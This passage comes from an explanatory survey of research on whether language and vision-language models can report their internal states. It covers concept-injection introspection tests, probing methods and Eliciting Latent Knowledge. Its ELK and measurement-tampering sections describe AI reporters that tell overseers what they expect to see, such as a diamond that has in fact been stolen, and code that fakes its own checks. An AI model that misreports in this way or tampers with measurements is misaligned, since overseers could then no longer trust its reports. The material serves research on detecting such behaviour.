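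- Without an injection, the model reported one in only 3 of 972 trials.
- It never reported an injection when the added vector had the same length but a random direction.
- When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention thoughts, the same injections produced the exact concept word in 3.3% of trials. In the main task the figure was 31.3%.
- The injections never produced a false "yes" to 100 unrelated factual questions.

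The paper's summary compares 35% with 3% for steering alone, but the two figures use different scoring rules. The 35% comes from a lenient rule that counts an answer as correct if it is closer in meaning to the injected concept than to any of the other 149. Steering alone scores 15.3% under that rule. The gap is still large when only the exact word counts, and those figures are more trustworthy because the lenient rule counts "loyalty" as correct for "dog".

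Gemma's "yes" is much stronger evidence than its "no." If half of all trials had an injection, a "yes" would be right about 99% of the time, but after a "no" there would still be a 36% chance that the researchers had injected something.

The other five models did worse:

| Model | Reports an injection | Identifies it (exact word) | Names it under steering alone | Reports it as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
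| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (50 concepts) | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | no usable answers | 48.7% |

Four of the models named the concept less often when asked about thoughts than under steering alone. LLaVA-1.5 can't be compared this way because it didn't follow the steering prompt. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because a model that answers "no" can't score in the main one. Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered "no", so its score stayed near zero whatever its activations contained. Qwen3-VL-8B is a clearer case of detection without identification, since it reported 61% of the injections but could name very few of them.

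### When a thought passes for a sight

Even Gemma's success depends heavily on how strongly the concept is injected. The image was a blank grey square. At half the usual strength, Gemma never named the injected concept as the object it saw. It did so in 22.7% of trials at the usual strength and in 51% at twice that strength.

When the picture contained a real object, detection of the injected concept fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and identification fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With real photographs, identification fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. Injecting the concept four layers earlier kept detection at 45% with an object in view, but the model correctly named both the object and the concept in only 9% of trials.

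To find where in the model the picture interferes, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the vectors at all 256 image positions with those of the grey image, from a chosen layer onward. Replacing them from layer 15 of 62 restored identification to 33.3%. When the replacement started at layer 25 or later, identification stayed below 3%, and the model reported the injected concept as visible in 69–77% of trials. By that depth, whatever suppresses the thought report had already passed from the image to the text positions. The researchers suggest that early processing creates a state indicating that there is something to see, and the injection then supplies what it is, but they didn't measure that state directly.

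Small changes to the prompt also mattered. Without the sentence stating that thoughts are separate from the image, identification fell to 10.0%, and the model reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials. Asking about the injection before the image reduced identification to zero.

Under another rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of concepts, although nothing had been injected. It gave "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The model may well have represented these associations, in which case it reported the content correctly but wrongly attributed it to an injection. InternVL3.5-8B made the same mistake on 150 of 151 images under the standard prompt.

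The researchers also injected concepts on the visual side, using directions computed from pictures instead of text. Injections inside Gemma's image encoder made the model report seeing the concept in up to 43% of trials, and injections at the image positions in an early layer of the language model did so in 62%. The model never reported the concept as a thought in either case. Random vectors at the image positions led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, so its answers can reflect a disturbance there that doesn't look like an object.

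These visual injections may not reveal a failure. The language model receives the image only as vectors. If someone alters them to resemble the vectors of a pizza, a sound system would answer "I see a pizza", just as it would for a forged photograph of one. Injections at the answer positions are a fairer test, because the vectors at the image positions stay intact and still conflict with the report.

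### Introspection or a sense that something is off

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, conclude that the evidence so far does not prove introspection in a strong sense. They require both *privileged access* and *second-order computation*. A model has privileged access if its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input. It performs second-order computation if it represents something about its own representations rather than just using them. Their experiments, like Lindsey's, use only text.

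In an older kind of experiment, a language model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings alone, before the network had processed them, and these probes predicted the labels about as well as the model did or better. The model could therefore have predicted the labels without consulting its internal states, so its success doesn't show that it has privileged access to them.

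Detecting concept injection does require privileged access, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separate the two with a trial in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, but its activations are not altered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these prompts as injections. Even when they could also answer that the text had been manipulated, they failed to distinguish manipulated text from altered activations, as did Gemma-3-27B, the model that did best on images.

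The objection is weaker against the image study, because a general anomaly signal can't supply the concept's name. Gemma also doesn't react to every disturbance of that size at the answer positions, since it never reported a random vector there. But it may react to any concept that the context doesn't explain, whether from an injection or a strange prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues didn't ask for reports on trials where the text steered the model toward a concept, so their results don't rule this out.

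Singh and colleagues add that accuracy alone cannot establish second-order computation. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, and be right nearly every time. That might be enough for someone who only wants a reliable warning, but the rule would miss an error with a different cause, such as an encoder mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian, if the vector's length were normal.

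### Having the information and reporting it

A text model can represent information that it fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which had been altered. Early in the model's training, a linear probe at the position where it answers identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, which is chance. At the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

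The high score at the end is weak evidence that a model could report subtler facts about its own processing. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, twenty times the relative strength used on Gemma. It left such a clear trace that a probe could locate it 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The trained model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

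In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that turn such a trace into an answer. Their three text-prompted models had to say which of ten marked words had received an injection, or answer "none". The researchers changed the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They found that 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influence whether the model names any word at all. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which word it names.

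Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%. When the gate heads' outputs were replaced with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried a location. A model can therefore answer "none" while part of the network carries the information needed to locate the injection.

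Gemma-3-27B shows a similar pattern on images. When the prompt asked about the injection first, the model never reported one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then added a direction that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no", and identification rose from zero to 38.7%. The direction contained nothing about the injected concept, so the concept must already have been available. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the same direction produced more "yes" answers but almost no correct names, and the model still wrongly reported the concept as something it saw.

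Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define introspection. No one has yet tested whether the same heads would let a model report an ordinary perceptual error.

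### What a model is able to put into words

If a network contains information that its answers leave out, is there a difference between the representations it can report and the rest? Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigate this in Claude models, almost entirely with text. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

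$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in the activation at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$. Multiplying by the output weights gives one direction for every word in the vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers call an activation's best approximation by a few of these directions its J-space component.

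The researchers split the vectors for many concepts into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and swapped that sport for another in just one of the two parts. Swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's small effect vanished when the researchers kept it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

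The method picks directions for their effect on words, so some link with reports is built in. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same length, which enlarges the J-space component about fourfold. More surprisingly, other uses of the same information don't depend on the J-space component. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

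Something similar could explain why a VLM can use visual information that it doesn't report, but the evidence for images is slight. In one example from the paper, the method finds words for a face while Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes a picture of one. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a proper test, showing a multimodal model the same image at many levels of contrast. If reportable content behaves as in the human brain, the J-space should switch on abruptly at some level of contrast while earlier layers respond gradually. An abrupt switch would hurt calibration if stated confidence depended on the J-space, because the model could then report a faint pedestrian as confidently as a clear one.

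### Objects that aren't in the photograph

*Object hallucination* occurs when a VLM describes something that isn't in the image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether injection can cause it when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. For each of 108 real photographs, they chose an object missing from its annotations and asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption.

| Injection | Captions that mention the absent object |
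|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | 0% |
| At the answer, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 5% |
| At the answer, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 42% |
| At the image positions, picture-derived direction, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 87% |

A test that relied on yes-or-no questions would have missed most of the problem. When asked questions such as "Is there a pizza in the image?", the model wrongly answered "yes" for 7% of the photographs without an injection and for 12–19% with one. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had much the same effect.

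The experiment shows that activating a concept internally is enough to add an object to a model's description of a real photograph. It does not show how often this happens without intervention. The researchers chose the direction, size and position of the vector behind the 87% result, and ordinary processing may rarely produce a similar one. A hallucinated fork may instead arise because the encoder represents a bright edge as a fork, or because the language model has learned that forks tend to appear beside plates.

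Researchers could test this on naturally occurring mistakes. They could collect captions that mention absent objects and remove the object's direction either at the image positions or where the model forms its answer. If the object disappeared from the caption only when the direction was removed at the image positions, the language model had received misleading visual evidence, and better reality monitoring would probably not have helped. If removing the direction where the answer forms was enough, the image vectors may still have contained evidence that the object was absent, which a model with working reality monitoring could have used.

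## Can a system be trained to report what it represents?

If a VLM's vectors contain evidence that its answers leave out, engineers could try to train the system to report that evidence. They would need labelled examples, and the labels usually come from people looking at the same pictures. Human labels work for a woman in plain view, but it is less clear what the system would learn to report about a scene that people misjudge.

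Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a research problem, now usually called ELK.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI system that guards a diamond with a camera and machinery too complicated for people to follow. A network called the *predictor* takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos they approve of. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor presumably has to represent the trick somewhere in its activations.

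Engineers therefore add a *reporter*, a readout that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's activations. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video and works out what a person would conclude from them.

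| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Obvious fake | No | No | No |
| The thief installs a flawless fake image | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

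Both reporters match all three labels, so they have the same training loss and the labels give no reason to expect one rather than the other. Image classifiers had the same problem when every Waterbirds training image showed the bird on its usual background.

Predictable mistakes in the labels make this problem worse because they lead training to favour the simulator over the translator. If people make such mistakes on 2% of the training cases, a perfect translator disagrees with 2% of the labels and a perfect simulator with none.

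*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a simulator. This second result is weaker than the title suggests. It assumes that the training method favours none of the optimally performing systems over the others. Real training has biases, such as one towards simple solutions, and these could favour either a simulator or a system that reports what it represents.

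One example from Friedl and colleagues is a drone with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator receives both feeds but can't interpret the raw LiDAR points, so the drone's system may estimate shapes and distances better than the person who labels its answers. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if it names the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. Honest answers therefore need not be calibrated, since "pedestrian" is equally honest whether the system assigns it a probability of 51% or 99%.

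### Rewards that a simulator can also earn

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and how each could fail.

One idea is to reward a reporter whose answers vary between cases that look the same on camera. A translator's answers depend on whether the diamond is there, while a simulator's don't. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.

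Another idea is to penalise sudden changes in answers, which would favour the translator over the simulator. In one example, a thief puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two video frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so a translator's answers should be too, but a simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". However, the penalty would have to measure change in the predictor's activations, and similar activations need not mean similar scenes. If the predictor stored its information as sentences, inserting "not" would be a small change that greatly altered the meaning.

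These counterexamples are hypothetical networks. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any proposal that could conceivably fail. Engineers with a particular system also need to know which reporter training is likely to produce, and finding out takes experiments.

### Looking for truth through consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, try to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

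1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Record a language model's activations for both. Subtract the average of each group, to remove the trace of the word itself.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The other term stops the probe from answering 50% every time.

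On ten text datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for their bias toward certain answers, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so this evidence that CCS can recover information missing from a model's answers comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

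The CCS formula also discourages calibration, because it rewards certainty even when the evidence is weak. Suppose the evidence makes a statement 70% likely to be true. The calibrated answers, 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation, have a loss of 0.09, while answers of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula, not only truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "there is a pedestrian" and 0 to its negation for every dark street photograph, and the reverse for every bright one. Its loss would be zero, even though it had measured only the lighting.

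The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe, so "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. In another test, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes recovered her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Unlike the random words, her opinion was arguably relevant to the answer, because the prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies.

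*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping the activations and normalising each group separately, which should remove such distractions before the probe is fitted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this on some of their tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and didn't think it changed their overall conclusion that no method they studied was reliable. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

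They also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no objective answer. A good method would give solutions very high or very low scores and value judgements intermediate ones, so nearly all the variance in the scores should come from the mathematics. For every method that used no labels from the task itself, mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variance. Some of these methods could rank the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but were about as confident on the value judgements. A camera system with the same fault would give a confident answer about what stands behind a van, where it cannot see.

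### Easy questions first

Researchers can also train a probe on labeled easy cases and test it on hard ones. They must know the answers to the hard cases, but the probe's training labels must not reveal them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) constructed such cases for 12 text tasks in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

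They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are the same, so the probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's, they differ. Mallen and colleagues measured success as

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

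The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions with correct labels.

The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of activations like those used in CCS, recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS itself recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions without labels, which is the intended way to use it. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, it was less predictable whether they would track the truth or the model's output.

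This is encouraging, because training on easy cases often produced something closer to a translator than to a copy of the model's answers. But the experiment may be easier than the real problem, because the models had already learned arithmetic and other facts before a short round of fine-tuning taught them Bob's mistakes. A VLM trained from the start to agree with human annotators might never form a separate representation of what the annotators missed.

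The AUROC also does not measure calibration. Mallen and colleagues built a warning signal from the probes' outputs at all layers, which measures how far these outputs are from those on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although its training included none of Bob's questions, but this result does not show whether the signal is calibrated either.

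Canavan and colleagues got less consistent results from easy training data. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family.

### When the measurements are wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short Python programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it. One part of the code is meant to protect the diamond and another part is meant to steal it. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault's contents. A program can make all three measurements falsely indicate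 that the diamond is there, for instance by leaving a hard rock in the vault and replacing the functions that measure shine and print the contents.

The training data include 5,000 simple programs for which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 others for which the investigator may use the measurements but not the truth. The task is to find the fakes among programs where all three measurements indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues report that their methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, all of them text or code, but left considerable room for improvement.

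Calibration alone wouldn't show that the reporter had succeeded. Of the 20,000 programs, 40% keep the diamond and pass all three measurements, and 10% pass them by tampering. Like System A, a reporter that gave every passing program an 80% chance of having kept the diamond would be calibrated on this set but unable to distinguish between the programs, so it couldn't identify any that had tampered.

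Engineers could run a similar test on a car with a camera and LiDAR. They could train a reporter on the system's joint representation, using labels from labellers who saw only clear camera images. They could then test it in strong glare, on people whom the LiDAR detected but the labellers missed. A human simulator would fail to report those people, just as the labellers did.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to use such differences in label quality. During training, the model is told the quality of the oversight behind each label. After training, it is asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. In the car example, some labels might come from people who saw only a thumbnail, others from people who saw the full image, and others from people who saw the image and an interpreted LiDAR scan. The model might learn from these labels how judgements change as evidence improves.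 But no training label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the labels don't determine how the model will extrapolate to one.

### Concept bottlenecks

Another approach is to build the report into the system. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the network first computes scores for concepts that people have named, then bases its final answer only on those scores. A pedestrian detector, for example, might score "upright figure", "wheels" and "on the road". A user can read the scores and correct a wrong one, and the network then recomputes its answer from the corrected scores.

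Engineers often train both steps together. With concept scores $c_k(x)$, true concept labels $t_k$, a final readout $f$ and the correct final answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{answer}}\bigl(f(c(x)),\, y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_k L_{\text{concept}}\bigl(c_k(x),\, t_k\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right.

This loss allows *leakage*, in which a concept score carries information besides the concept it is named after. Suppose the only concept is "upright figure", and half of the images with an upright figure show a pedestrian and half show a statue. If the score could only be yes or no, the final readout could do no better than 50% on these images, for a log loss of 0.69. But the score can be any number between 0 and 1. If the network gives pedestrians 0.95 and statues 0.85, a sharp threshold at 0.9 separates them perfectly, and the average concept loss only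 rises from 0 to about 0.11. Scores of 0.999 and 0.997 would also work with a sharp enough readout and add just 0.002, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't reliably prevent leakage.

The system still assigns the right concept to every image, since all the scores are far above 0.5. But the score is no longer the probability that the image shows an upright figure, which is 100% for statues too. If a user raises a statue's score from 0.85 to 1 because the figure is plainly upright, the system wrongly reports a pedestrian.

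Training the concept scores separately removes the pressure to encode extra information in them, but they may still contain some. For example, a concept detector may give less confident scores for statues, and the final readout can learn to use that difference. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that learned concept scores carried information beyond their concepts, and that the obvious remedies didn't fully work. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents the problem in this example, but it also discards the uncertainty that a calibrated report needs. Adding a concept for statues would be better, but someone would have to recognize the need for it.

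### Asking about activations in plain language

A concept bottleneck can report only the concepts on its list. LatentQA, a 2024 method, instead trains a language model as a *decoder* that answers free-form questions about another model's activations. The investigator runs the other model on a text, stores its activations and inserts them into the decoder's input where word vectors normally go. The decoder is trained on questions whose answers are known from how the text was produced.

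Such a decoder is a very powerful probe, so it might reconstruct the text from the activations and work out the answer itself. Activation Oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented in 2025, provide some evidence against this explanation. These decoders were trained on a wider range of tasks and could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that weren't in the text it was reading. On four main tests, the best of them did at least as well as other methods that use a model's internals. The tests score whether each answer is right, but they don't measure how often the decoder is right when it sounds certain.

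Both projects worked with language models reading text, but a VLM is already much like a decoder for visual activations, because it learns from questions and answers about images. In Fu and colleagues' matching tests, VLMs did far worse than a direct comparison of the encoder's vectors. So training a decoder on many questions doesn't guarantee that it will extract what a much simpler readout can.

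Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that the decoder's answers are also unavailable to the model it describes. He trains language models to report on their own computation. Most of his models are mixtures of experts, which send each word through a few of many small subnetworks. He asks them, for example, which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat", and what probability the model assigned to the word that came next. The correct answers come from the recorded activations.

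Because training changes the model's weights, it can also change the correct answers, so Geiping computes each answer from the same run that he trains on. He also counts questions less if their answer can be guessed from the word alone, using a table of the most common answers. This matters because Singh and colleagues found that earlier tests of self-report were open to such guessing. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, models that had only examples in the prompt to learn from did little better than always giving the most common label.

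Geiping's fine-tuned models learned most of the tasks, including naming experts and likely alternatives to the next word, and could answer in conversations arranged differently from the training ones. They apparently couldn't learn to state how much of the routing weight the leading expert received. When tiny numerical differences decided between two nearly tied experts, the models named one of the two but could only guess which one had been selected.

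These reports describe the model's internal states, whereas the reward methods for stated confidence train the model to give a number that is scored on whether its answer is right. A VLM that reported its token probabilities perfectly would say 99% whenever it had assigned 99% to its answer, including on the pictures where Zhang found that such answers were wrong. In Geiping's tests, learning to report internal states left the models' truthfulness broadly unchanged.
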